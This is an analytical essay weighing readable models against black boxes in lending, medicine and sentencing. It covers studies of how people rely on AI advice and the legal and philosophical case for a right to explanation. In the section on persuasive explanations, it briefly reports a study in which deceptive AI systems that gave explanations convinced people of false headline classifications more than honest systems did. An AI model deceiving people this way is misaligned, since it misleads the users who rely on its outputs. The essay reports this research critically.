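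These results count against Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems "because they can't". The foundation models are neural networks, and they now lead on tables from many fields. TabArena doesn't sort its datasets by noise, so the claim might still hold for the noisiest. It also splits each dataset at random, which leaves out the distribution shift a hospital or bank would face. Foundation models also lead on BeyondArena, a suite of 142 datasets that includes splits by time and by group, but Cheng and colleagues list no explainable boosting machine there.

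A model that ranks high may not perform best on a particular hospital's records. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that the foundation model TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 on MIMIC, a large collection of hospital records, while XGBoost scored 0.819. TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on smaller datasets about diabetes and heart disease.

### Images, signals and text

The columns in a table already have meanings, such as age or debt, but a model of images has to work out meaningful features from pixels that mean nothing individually. Deep networks do this far better than any formula a person could read, and Rudin's 2025 paper acknowledges that extremely complex networks dominate work on images and language.

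Researchers have narrowed the accuracy gap by adding a readable final step to a network. Rudin says prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with past cases, were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. Hatherley and colleagues cite similar work on sequences and brain signals. But such networks are harder to understand fully than a scorecard, so the gap has shrunk partly because researchers accept a weaker kind of readability.

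People can also turn raw data into features themselves, as neurologists do when they name the EEG patterns for the seizure scorecard. The New York team likewise built readable models from data that included free text. Making features by hand takes expert time for every new case or dataset, and hospitals often buy a model to save that time.

The Rashomon argument gives more reason to hope for an accurate short model with some medical images than with photographs of chairs. A mammogram may show almost conclusively whether a mass is present, but whether a woman will develop cancer in the next two years depends on much that the image doesn't show. Because predicting future cancer is a noisy problem, a short model might do well at it once the image is converted into meaningful features.

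### What one point is worth

Suppose 100,000 people have a mole scanned and 2,000 of them have melanoma. A readable model that is one percentage point less accurate than a black box makes 1,000 more errors. If the extra errors are all false alarms, specificity falls by about one point, but if they are all missed melanomas, sensitivity falls by 50 points. A hospital that knows only the loss of accuracy can't tell how serious it is.

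A loss of one point in sensitivity is easier to judge. Suppose the black box finds 90% of 2,000 melanomas and the readable model finds 89%, with the same number of false alarms. The readable model misses 20 more. If doctors catch 20 of the 200 that the black box misses, they and the model together find 1,820. To match that with the readable model, doctors would have to catch 40 of the 220 it misses, or 18% instead of 10%. They might manage it if they could see, for example, that the model ignores recent changes in a mole.

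For a bank, the comparison is partly about money. Suppose it makes 10,000 loans, earns $800 on each one repaid and loses $6,000 on each default. If using the readable model leads to one more default per 100 loans, the bank is $680,000 worse off, and 100 more people have a default on their record. To justify using that model, better corrections, fewer disputes or fairer treatment would have to be worth at least that much.

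Rudin suggests two further benefits that could help offset such a loss. One is fewer data-entry errors. If 1% of entries are wrong, 73% of forms as long as the one for COMPAS would contain an error, but only 3% of forms with three entries would. Each entry matters more on the short form, though. If an error leads to a wrong decision on 2% of the faulty long forms and 20% of the faulty short ones, typing errors would make about 1.5% of decisions wrong with the long form and 0.6% with the short one. That difference of about 0.9 points would make up most of a one-point loss in accuracy. But a model that isn't readable can use a short form too. Petkovic found in several biomedical problems that a random forest was almost as accurate with only the top 2% to 4% of its inputs.

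The other benefit of a readable score is that people can combine it with facts it leaves out. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. A judge with a scorecard could see that omission. The judge could also see that the card already counts past arrests, and so avoid counting them twice. Publishing a black box's inputs would reveal the omission too, but a scorecard also shows how many points each fact adds, which gives the judge a scale for weighing the missing one. Nobody has tested how well judges then weigh it.

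### Who has to prove it

London's charge of "lethal prejudice" puts the burden of proof on anyone who prefers a less accurate model. Rudin would put it on anyone who wants to use a black box, and makes two proposals. The stronger one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if there is a readable model that performs equally well. Selling the black box anyway could count as false advertising. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

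A company could never fully meet the stronger proposal's burden of proof, because nobody can prove that no accurate readable model exists. CORELS can prove that it has found the best rule list for its training data, but a scorecard or an additive model might still do better. A regulator would have to accept evidence of a serious search instead. It would also have to define how close two models' accuracy must be to count as "the same". A test on 1,000 cases measures an accuracy of 90% only to within about two percentage points, so the rule would need a stated margin, such as the 0.005 in AUC that Bin Tareaf and colleagues fixed in advance.

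Cost is a fair objection to both proposals. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. They found no stable ranking in classification, so a serious search means trying several methods. Methods that aim for very short models also took much longer to train. Still, training often takes little computing time. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an explainable boosting machine on the income data in four minutes. Expert time is a larger expense, and Rudin concedes that many organisations lack people with the right training, but argues that a flawed model costs even more when the stakes are high. That argument is convincing for a sentencing tool used across a state, but less so for a small clinic.

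Trade secrets are a harder problem for the stronger proposal. A company can charge for each COMPAS score, but nobody would pay for each use of three public rules. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, and admits that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies out of useful work. The weaker proposal lets a company keep its formula secret, but it also asks the company to build a readable model to compare with its own product, and the company gains if that model does badly. Rudin has described the same temptation among researchers, who tune their own methods more carefully than the methods they compare against. An independent tester with access to the data would be a better judge. The FICO competition worked somewhat like this, since outsiders supplied a readable model that the organisers hadn't asked for.

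Some companies say that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. Rudin answers that a model people can game is badly designed, since whatever raises a credit score should also make someone a better borrower. That is a good answer for inputs such as debts, which applicants can reduce only by paying them off, and for age and past convictions, which they can't change. It fails for fraud, because redesigning the model won't make a thief honest. A thief who reads that a bank checks transfers above $5,000 will send $4,900.

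Both proposals also depend on who decides what counts as readable. Laub and colleagues would let experts in each field list the requirements a model must meet, and even a model built from neural networks could pass. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the charts from explainable boosting machines are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's model, which produces simpler charts, matched the accuracy of standard additive models on six benchmarks but only approached that of models that include pairs of features. On TabArena, counting only linear models as readable, and not the explainable boosting machine, would lower the readable side's rating from 1,254 to 988. A company selling a black box would therefore favour a strict definition, which would make its readable rivals look worse.

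The weaker proposal is better suited to this disagreement. A company could test a short scorecard, an additive model and its black box on the same cases and report the accuracy of each, listing missed cancers and false alarms separately. A hospital could then decide how readable a model it needs and see how many cancers that model would miss.

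## Whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes

A count of the cancers a model misses measures the model working alone, but in a hospital or bank a person usually sees the output and then decides. Buijsman uses this fact to argue that even people who care only about outcomes have a reason to want explanations. Such people favour the most accurate model because they expect it to lead to the fewest wrong decisions, but that follows only if the person deciding accepts the model's correct outputs and rejects its wrong ones. People are often bad at both. If explanations helped them tell correct outputs from wrong ones, explanations would be worth having for the outcomes alone.

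Buijsman also expects explanations to improve outcomes later, by helping developers repair models and helping people challenge wrong decisions. But Buijsman accepts that outcomes give no reason to reject an opaque model if it leads to better decisions despite these problems. The MASAI trial of breast screening may be an example. So the argument depends on how badly people use unexplained outputs and whether explanations help them use outputs better.

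### Ignoring good advice

When a question has two possible answers, a model normally changes a person's accuracy only where the two disagree:

accuracy with the model = accuracy alone + (*r* × A) − (*w* × B)

A is the share of cases in which the person is wrong at first and the model is right. B is the share in which the person is right at first and the model is wrong. People switch to the model's answer in a fraction *r* of the first kind of case and a fraction *w* of the second. Ideally *r* would be 1 and *w* would be 0. A low *r* is under-reliance, and a high *w* is over-reliance.

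*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measured both rates in an online experiment with 199 people. Each person judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After judging each review, they saw a model's verdict and could change their answer. About half of the participants also saw LIME highlights on the words that most influenced the model's verdict. Everyone earned 12 cents for each correct answer.

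| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the model was right (*r*) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Switched when the model was wrong (*w*) | 28.1% | 30.6% |
| Accuracy before seeing the model | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy afterwards | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Without highlights, people switched to the model's verdict about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so they were hardly telling the two apart. With highlights, they switched 9 points more often when the model was right, a borderline result (p = 0.05). The highlights did not help people resist wrong verdicts; switching when the model was wrong rose slightly, though that could easily be chance.

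Buijsman cites the fall from 55.5% to 53.9% as evidence that a model with 86% accuracy made no difference, because people stuck to their own answers. The 86% is the model's general accuracy, but Schemmer and colleagues picked the reviews so that it was right about only half of them. Anyone who followed it every time would have scored 50%, so people did no worse overall by ignoring it.

The switching rates are better evidence for Buijsman's point. Suppose people who are right 55% of the time use a model that really is right 86% of the time, its errors are independent of theirs, and they switch at the rates in the table. They would be right about 64% of the time with the verdict alone and 68% with highlights. Both are improvements, but each is less than half of the model's 31-point advantage.

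What people are told about a model's accuracy also has little effect on how often they agree with it. In an experiment by Yin and others that Buijsman describes, people who had read that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those who had read that it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time.

### Accepting bad advice

Over-reliance can get worse as a model improves. Dell'Acqua explains this mathematically in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, and a simplified example shows why. Suppose a recruiter finds it worth checking a job application only if the model has more than a 20% chance of being wrong, and checking always reveals the right answer. If the model is right 75% of the time, the recruiter checks every application and makes no mistakes. If the model improves to 85%, the recruiter stops checking and gets 15% of applications wrong. This is rational for the recruiter,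 since checking takes effort, but the employer gets worse decisions with the better model.

To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to review 44 applications, choosing whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. One group worked without AI. The others had a model that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and they knew which. The first 12 applications were for practice, and the analysis left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

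Recruiters with the 75% model spent longer on each application than those with the 85% model, and they judged the candidates better. However, the difference in judgment was statistically significant only on a 10-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not in the share of correct decisions. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker model. They were more willing to go against the model's advice, which made them do worse when the model was always right.

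Dell'Acqua found that both imperfect models improved recruiters' decisions on average compared with no AI, and that the perfect model improved them most. Popular accounts exaggerate this result. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a book by Ethan Mollick which states that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none. The experiment shows that the better of two models can be the less useful one, but it didn't test explanations.

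Training people to use a model may not help them catch its mistakes. Buijsman describes a study of 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4 on a business problem that it handled poorly. Those who used it gave answers 23% worse than those of consultants who worked without it. Consultants who were first briefly trained to use GPT-4 did even worse, perhaps because they copied its output more readily.

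### Adding explanations

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of the earlier experiments. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. (Guo and colleagues mistakenly say it covers 370 studies.) An effect size here is a difference in average performance divided by the typical spread of scores, which makes it possible to pool results from different tasks.

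| Person and model together, compared with | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Whichever of the two was better alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The person alone, where the person was better | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| The model alone, where the model was better | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

Seeing an explanation made no significant difference. This is a weak test of any particular kind of explanation, because it combines all kinds and compares experiments that differed in many other ways. But a large benefit from explanations in general would probably have shown up.

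The table partly supports Buijsman, since people who work with a model more accurate than they are do worse than the model would alone. But it also shows that people usually do better with a model than without one, so the claim that opaque models often make outcomes worse goes too far. Where the model is more accurate than the person, someone who cares only about outcomes could also remove the person instead of adding an explanation, a remedy Buijsman would not welcome.

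One reason to keep human oversight is that the law often requires it for high-risk systems, as the EU's AI Act does. Vaccaro and colleagues give a more substantial reason, which is that people might prevent rare errors that do far more harm than ordinary ones. Average accuracy would hardly reflect that benefit. But this argument still needs evidence that people catch those rare errors, given how often they miss common ones.

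In October 2026 the same researchers published an update carried out by AI agents and limited to generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. This time, people improved more over working alone when the AI's output came with explanations (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as exploratory, because they tested many links and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. They also report it only for the comparison with people working alone, and explanations that merely persuaded people to follow a model that outperformed them would produce the same result.

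Experiments that separate correct from incorrect advice are more informative. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared people who received a model's advice with and without explanations in words. Explanations raised appropriate reliance (following correct advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points when the advice was a single combined verdict, and by 3.8 points when it was broken down by type of data. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

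The evidence from medicine is similar, with one exception. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to a model's advice, but does not necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong. Buijsman lists a 2023 study by Nagendran and others, on prescribing, among those that found little or no improvement. The exception is a study of radiologists by Senoner and others (2024), which Hatherley and colleagues cite in defence of explanations. With saliency maps, the radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. The study supports the case for explanations because the radiologists became more likely both to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

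### Cheap checks and expert knowledge

The results may be mixed partly because explanations differ in how much they reduce the work of checking. The recruiter checks only when the risk of error exceeds 20%. An explanation that halved the work of checking might lower that threshold to 10%, and the recruiter would then also check the outputs of the 85% accurate model. Buijsman cites two studies that fit this account, Vasconcelos and others (2023) and de Jong and others (2025). Both used explanations designed to make the particular task easier to check, and both found less over-reliance and better performance.

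Highlighted words do little to help people check whether a hotel review is fake. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) used this task in its experiment partly because explanations can't prove which answer is right. It cites earlier work in which people alone reached at most 62% accuracy, while a simple linear model reached about 87%. A reader who sees that a certain word influenced the model's prediction still can't confirm that the review is fake. By contrast, the note about the blank income field gave the loan officer something to check with a phone call.

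Readers can also check the reasoning behind an answer to a puzzle. Buijsman describes a 2024 experiment by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either only answers or answers with explanations. Those who got only answers relied on the chatbot more, and continued to do so after its accuracy fell.

It also matters whether the person knows something the model doesn't. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an earlier study that kept the interface, participant pool and model accuracy the same across different tasks.

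| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. Similarly, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* reports that in a dermatology study by Xu and others, a language model's explanations made lay people more likely to accept wrong advice, while experienced physicians were more resistant to it.

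Professional training doesn't guarantee that people will do well on cases where a model does poorly. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 physicians chose treatments for complex sepsis cases, a type of case on which the study's model also performed poorly. Without AI advice, the physicians picked the best treatment only 47.1% of the time. Hospitals that count on doctors to catch a model's errors are assuming that doctors do better on the cases it gets wrong, but both can do poorly on the same cases.

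### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can make a wrong output more convincing. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which people rated how much they believed true and false headlines after an AI had classified them, honestly or deceptively. Deceptive systems that explained themselves were more convincing than honest ones. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which explanations with no real content won about as much trust as genuine ones.

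*Beware of “Explanations” of AI* gives the example of a doctor who accepts flawed advice because the explanation fits what the doctor already believes. An explanation that disclosed an odd factor would have been more useful, even though it would have been less persuasive.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. The two may work differently in fact-checking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, while people who used its explanations reported relying on it more. These findings are correlations, so distrust of the AI may be what leads people to look for evidence.

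Telling people how accurate a model is may help them more than explaining its output. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment with hotel reviews, in which some people saw a heatmap of important words and others saw the model's accuracy. The two groups were about equally close to the right overall level of reliance, but those who saw the accuracy were better at telling when the model was more likely than they were to be right, probably because a heatmap doesn't show how often the model is right. Stating the accuracy may not always help, though, since people in Yin's experiment barely adjusted to the accuracy they had read about.

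### Whether the failures count against understanding

Buijsman accepts that highlighted features and counterfactuals have brought little or no improvement, but argues that these explanations failed to explain the model. In some of these studies, people who saw explanations were also no better at predicting what the model would do with new inputs, and most philosophers think that someone who grasps an explanation of a thing should be better able to predict it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if people did understand the model.

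Buijsman's reading is fair for studies that measured understanding and found none. But it could be used to dismiss any unwelcome result if every explanation that fails to improve decisions counts as a bad explanation for that reason. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure understanding separately. They could first confirm that an explanation enables people to predict the model's outputs, including its wrong ones, and then test whether those people overrule more of its errors. If they repeatedly didn't, that would be strong evidence against Buijsman's reading.

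Some existing results come close to such a test. Buijsman lists a 2021 study by Wang and Yin among the failures, but Hatherley and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations helped people predict how a model's outputs would change. Schemmer and colleagues break down its results by type of explanation. One of the four types improved reliance, and the other three had no effect. If the same type also improved prediction, the study would support Buijsman after all.

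Readable models are a harder test of whether explanations help, because the formula itself is the explanation, so poor results can't be blamed on a poor approximation. In a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a short, readable formula were better at predicting the model's outputs but worse at correcting its large mistakes, possibly because the extra detail distracted them. Schemmer and colleagues cite this study among those in which people relied too much on wrong outputs.

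This pattern counts against Buijsman, at least for lay people assessing apartments. A defender could reply that applying a formula takes only limited understanding, since someone can do the sum correctly without noticing that this apartment is unlike the ones the formula came from. The reply is plausible, but it implies that an explanation must provide more than a readable formula.

The result does less to weaken the case for using readable models during development. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule by studying a model without time pressure and looking for anything absurd. A doctor using the finished model has only a few minutes for one patient, and may never read the line of the formula that matters.

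### Giving the model a different job

Buijsman admits that nobody can yet explain complex models well enough to meet these needs, but doesn't conclude that hospitals and insurers should stop using them. People must be able to explain the final decision, which is hard when the model's output is itself a decision, because the person can only agree or object. Buijsman therefore recommends using the model for another part of the work, so that the person decides for reasons they can state without mentioning the model.

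Experiments on dividing the work between people and AI are scarce but encouraging. The 2024 review found three that assigned each separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect, compared with the better of the two alone, was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it could be a loss or a large gain. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results than the person alone (p = 0.005) and the better of the two alone (p = 0.031), though these associations are also exploratory.

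Buijsman's first of three examples is a sepsis system built by Zhang and others in 2024. It suggests hypotheses to consider and the tests that would most reduce the uncertainty, then leaves the doctor to make the diagnosis from test results that any colleague can examine. This removes the temptation to copy a verdict, but doctors could still over-rely on the system when deciding what to test for. If it never suggests testing for a certain infection, a busy doctor may not think of it. The doctor's explanation of the diagnosis would then be true but omit the missing suggestion that led to the mistake.

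In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of breast screening by Dembrower and others (2023), a model replaced one of the two usual readers. A radiologist and the model read each mammogram independently, and by Buijsman's account a flag from either sent the woman for further tests. This saved radiologists a lot of time and raised sensitivity. The radiologist couldn't over-rely on the model's reading because they hadn't seen it, whereas radiologists in MASAI could see the model's marks as they worked.

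A second reader helps find more cancers only if it misses different ones from the first. If the radiologist and the model each find 75% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, together they find about 94%, but if they miss the same cancers, they still find only 75%. False alarms also add up, so two readers who each wrongly flag a different 3% of healthy women would send 6% of them for tests. When only the model has flagged a mammogram, the radiologist can't tell the woman why she has to come back, although the doctors who do the follow-up tests can explain their diagnosis.

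The third example, from Zerilli and others (2019), is a health insurer that automates only approvals. A model scores each claim, and the company pays the high-scoring ones immediately and regularly checks the model's accuracy. An employee examines every other claim without the model's help and approves many of them. Anyone whose claim is refused can therefore get reasons from the person who refused it. The employee knows that the model didn't approve the claim, which might bias them against it. The company tries to prevent this by presenting these claims as complicated cases that need human attention.

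People whose claims go to an employee also wait longer, and the model's scores determine which claims those are. If the model gave low scores to claims from one ethnic group more often than to equally valid claims from others, that group would get its money later, even if the employees treated everyone alike. To detect this delay, the insurer would have to compare waiting times as well as refusals.

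This design suits insurance because a wrongly approved claim costs the company money and doesn't hurt the claimant. A bank that automated only its approvals would protect applicants less, since a loan can ruin a borrower who can't repay it. For a skin scanner, neither answer is safe to automate, because a wrong "Investigate Further" can lead to a needless biopsy and a wrong "Monitor" can let a melanoma spread.

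## What is owed to the person refused a loan

A claimant can ask an employee for reasons when an insurer leaves every refusal to its staff, but an applicant refused by a model may have nobody to ask. Most arguments for giving such applicants an explanation are based on some benefit, such as fewer errors or less discrimination. An applicant whom the bank was right to refuse, and whose next application will fail too, gets none of these benefits. Some philosophers think the bank still owes this applicant an explanation. Buijsman cites a parallel from the courts, where fairness entitles defendants to a hearing even if the court would reach the right verdict without one.

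### Speaking up for oneself

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, gives the most detailed argument:

1. People have a right to something if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a standing threat, does so better than the alternatives, and costs nobody more than they could reasonably be asked to bear.
2. People have such an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to influence the rules they live under, to plan around those rules, and to get mistakes corrected.
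3. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
5. Explanations can be provided at a tolerable cost.
6. So people have a right to explanation.

The second premise applies to institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them. Kafka's Josef K., whom the state arrests and executes without naming his crime, is the extreme case. Vredenburgh includes private institutions that distribute goods people need, and credit is a good example in a society where few can buy a home without borrowing. The interest would be weaker if the government made banks use different scoring models, since an applicant rejected under one bank's criteria could try another bank.

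The fourth premise is the most open to attack. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs that required personality tests and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, used that fact to file a discrimination complaint, although no employer had explained its decision. Evidence of wrongdoing therefore seems to have been enough to contest the rejections without an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't recognise such evidence. To contest a decision, they need to know why a factor is supposed to matter.

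That reply shows that Behm needed expertise, which a free lawyer could also have supplied. But even a lawyer needs some information about the decision. Behm happened to hear about his score. If he had received only a refusal, his father would have had nothing to put in a complaint.

The premise about cost is open to challenge because simple explanations may be too inaccurate to use, detailed ones may be too hard to understand, and tailoring one to every applicant would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes high-level descriptions of the rules and free experts who help people apply them, much as caseworkers help people claim welfare. In Australia, a government program looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. It sent false debt notices to seasonal workers, who earned most of their income in a few months. Once campaigners publicised the method,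 people could see that their notices were wrong, even without an explanation of their individual cases.

Vredenburgh would demand more for credit, because the stakes are high and American law already treats credit as something like an entitlement by requiring lenders to give reasons for every refusal. For such goods, the right to explanation would rule out procedures so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to satisfy them.

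This argument can cover applicants whom the bank was right to refuse. The bank doesn't know in advance which of its refusals are mistaken, so it can't limit explanations to those. The right also protects an ability that people can value even if they never use it, like the ability to appeal against a conviction.

### Planning a life

An explanation can also matter to someone who has no complaint. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) describes a hypothetical system, GOV-1, that selects candidates for all government jobs. It is fair and more reliable than any alternative, applicants can demand human review of their cases, and the government takes responsibility for the system's errors. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job therefore can't tell whether to aim for higher grades or a term abroad, or whether leaving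 the student union for an extra mathematics course was a mistake.

Vaassen concludes that opacity undermines autonomy, the ability to shape one's life through deliberate choices, even when it causes no wrong decisions. It also makes people less responsible for what happens to them, since they can't be blamed for failing to meet criteria they didn't know. By the same reasoning, someone saving for a house needs to know before they apply whether a lender will give more weight to their debts or to a change of job.

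This means that a useful explanation should describe a pattern that holds across many cases. If a username without numerals raised one narrow group's chances of getting a loan by 0.02%, nobody would need to know. A list of which nodes in a neural network became active would be accurate but wouldn't help the applicant. The argument is weaker for factors people can't change, though learning that a plan is hopeless may still help someone choose another.

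### Power that the public can inspect

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that the wider public is owed explanations. Those who govern need the public's authorisation and must keep within limits the public has set. Citizens can't enforce those limits, or withdraw their authorisation, unless they can tell how the power is being used. In Lazar's example, a town's computer secretly picks 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up litter, nobody can verify the constable's authority, so the town has failed to confer any.

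On this account, the duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community. The person harmed by a well-justified decision may have no complaint, but everyone else can still object if the decision-maker had no right to make it. Officials could often meet the duty by explaining the decision system to a reasonably competent citizen, without writing to everyone it affects.

This argument is harder to apply to a bank. Lazar lists judgements of creditworthiness among the ways companies hold power over people, but his examples of governing are government agencies and social media companies. One lender among many hardly governs its applicants. A credit bureau comes closer if its score determines what most lenders do, because it then in effect sets the rules for borrowing. The argument therefore supports making such a bureau publish its method, but gives little support to a claim by each refused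 borrower.

### Critics of the right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations sometimes serve important purposes. Cordasco and colleagues argue that self-advocacy can't by itself support such a right. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and can be independently checked, but in some fields decision-makers have to discover what matters as they go. A publisher choosing novels, for example, could announce checkable criteria in advance only by ignoring much of what makes a novel good. Requiring full explanations in such fields would make decisions worse. Cordasco and colleagues think people are sometimes owed explanations for other reasons, such as legality, fairness and trust.

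Lending is less open-ended than publishing. Lenders record whether a loan was repaid, and short, readable models have sometimes predicted default about as well as complex ones, as in FICO's 2018 competition. The objection is strong against a universal right, but it may not rule out a right limited to credit.

Other critics would accept facts about the whole system. Buijsman describes proposals, including one of his own, for organisations to disclose their system's aims, performance and biases, and whether human oversight works. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that people harmed by an algorithm usually want action rather than an explanation, and that outside audits might achieve more. Audits are better than explanations for finding discrimination.

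Buijsman replies that system-level facts don't help with individual mistakes. A model can be acceptable overall and still be wrong about one person. If a bank reports that its model is 92% accurate and treats men and women alike, an applicant whose file contains a stranger's debts learns nothing about that error.

Access to the file would expose the debts, but people can accept every fact and still dispute the reasoning. Someone might agree that they have been in their job for only ten months, but object that they moved there for a promotion. They can't object unless they know that time in the job counted against them. One proposed framework would let people suggest a different cutoff and make the organisation defend its own. Buijsman doubts that it would work for opaque systems, because nobody knows where their cutoffs are.

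### What American lenders must tell applicants

The United States has for decades required lenders to give reasons, which makes it the longest test of whether lenders can afford this duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, cover "adverse actions", such as refusing credit. The lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days, and the notice must either state specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them.

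The reasons a lender gives must be the principal ones for the refusal. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards. The official interpretation of the rule suggests giving no more than four reasons, and they must relate to factors the lender scored. If a car loan was refused partly because of the car's age, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see why it matters. But the lender needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant, by how much, or what would have led to approval.

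The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the rule, applied it to complex models in two circulars. In the first, issued in May 2022, the Bureau said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It added in a note that because post-hoc methods approximate the model, a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

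The second circular, in September 2023, covered the bureau's sample form, a checklist of common reasons. Lenders may not tick the nearest item if it isn't the real reason. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be accurate enough. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped also couldn't simply cite "purchasing history".

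Circulars are guidance, and they bind lenders less firmly than the rule they interpret. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, so lenders have less reason to expect it to enforce its own readings of the rule. The duty to give reasons doesn't depend on the circulars, because the Act itself requires a statement of specific reasons, and only Congress can repeal that requirement. The bureau proposed changes to other parts of Regulation B in November 2025, but they would not change the notice requirement.

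### One refusal explained in different ways

Even a lender that wants to give accurate reasons has to decide what makes a reason principal. Suppose a bank uses a scorecard, adapted from an example by Lumadjeng and colleagues, that adds 5 risk points for heavy use of available credit, 3 for a short time in a job, and 2 for a missed payment on the applicant's credit record. The bank refuses anyone with 6 points or more.

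An applicant owes $8,000 on a credit card with a $10,000 limit, has been in their job for ten months, and has a missed payment on record. Of the bank's applicants, 80% use at least half of their credit, 10% have been in their job for less than two years, and 25% have a missed payment.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses at least half of available credit | 5 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
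| Less than two years in the job | 3 | 0.3 | +2.7 |
| Missed payment on record | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Total | 10 | 4.8 | +5.2 |

Ranked by points, heavy credit use is the main reason for the refusal, followed by the short time in the job. A feature attribution such as SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant, which gives the differences in the last column. By that measure, the short time in the job comes first and the missed payment second. Credit use comes last because most applicants use a lot of credit.

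A counterfactual explanation includes only credit use. Paying the card down to just under $5,000 would have reduced the total to 5 points, and the bank would have approved the loan. No other single change would have been enough, because the total would still have been 7 without the job points and 8 without the missed payment.

These accounts disagree even though all of them describe the scorecard exactly. The disagreement matters most when a notice has room for only some of the factors. If this bank listed two, the attributions would leave out credit use, the only factor that could have reversed the refusal if changed alone. American rules would allow this ranking. Under the official interpretation, a lender may choose reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who barely passed. Both methods put credit use last if the three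 factors occur independently of each other.

Suppose the missed payment belongs to a stranger with the same name. The counterfactual doesn't mention the payment, so the applicant wouldn't learn of the error. The full points table, the full attributions, or an American notice listing all three reasons would show the missed payment. A lender that relied on a credit bureau's report must also name the bureau and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

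Correcting the error would reduce the total to 8, which is still a refusal, but it would give the applicant another way to qualify. After 14 more months in the job, they would have 5 points and could get the loan without paying anything off. If the error remained, they would have 7 points and be refused again. An applicant who can't find $3,000 therefore needs the explanation that reveals the error, but the counterfactual is more useful to one who has the money. For similar reasons, Vaassen thinks people should be offered several realistic options instead of only the smallest change.

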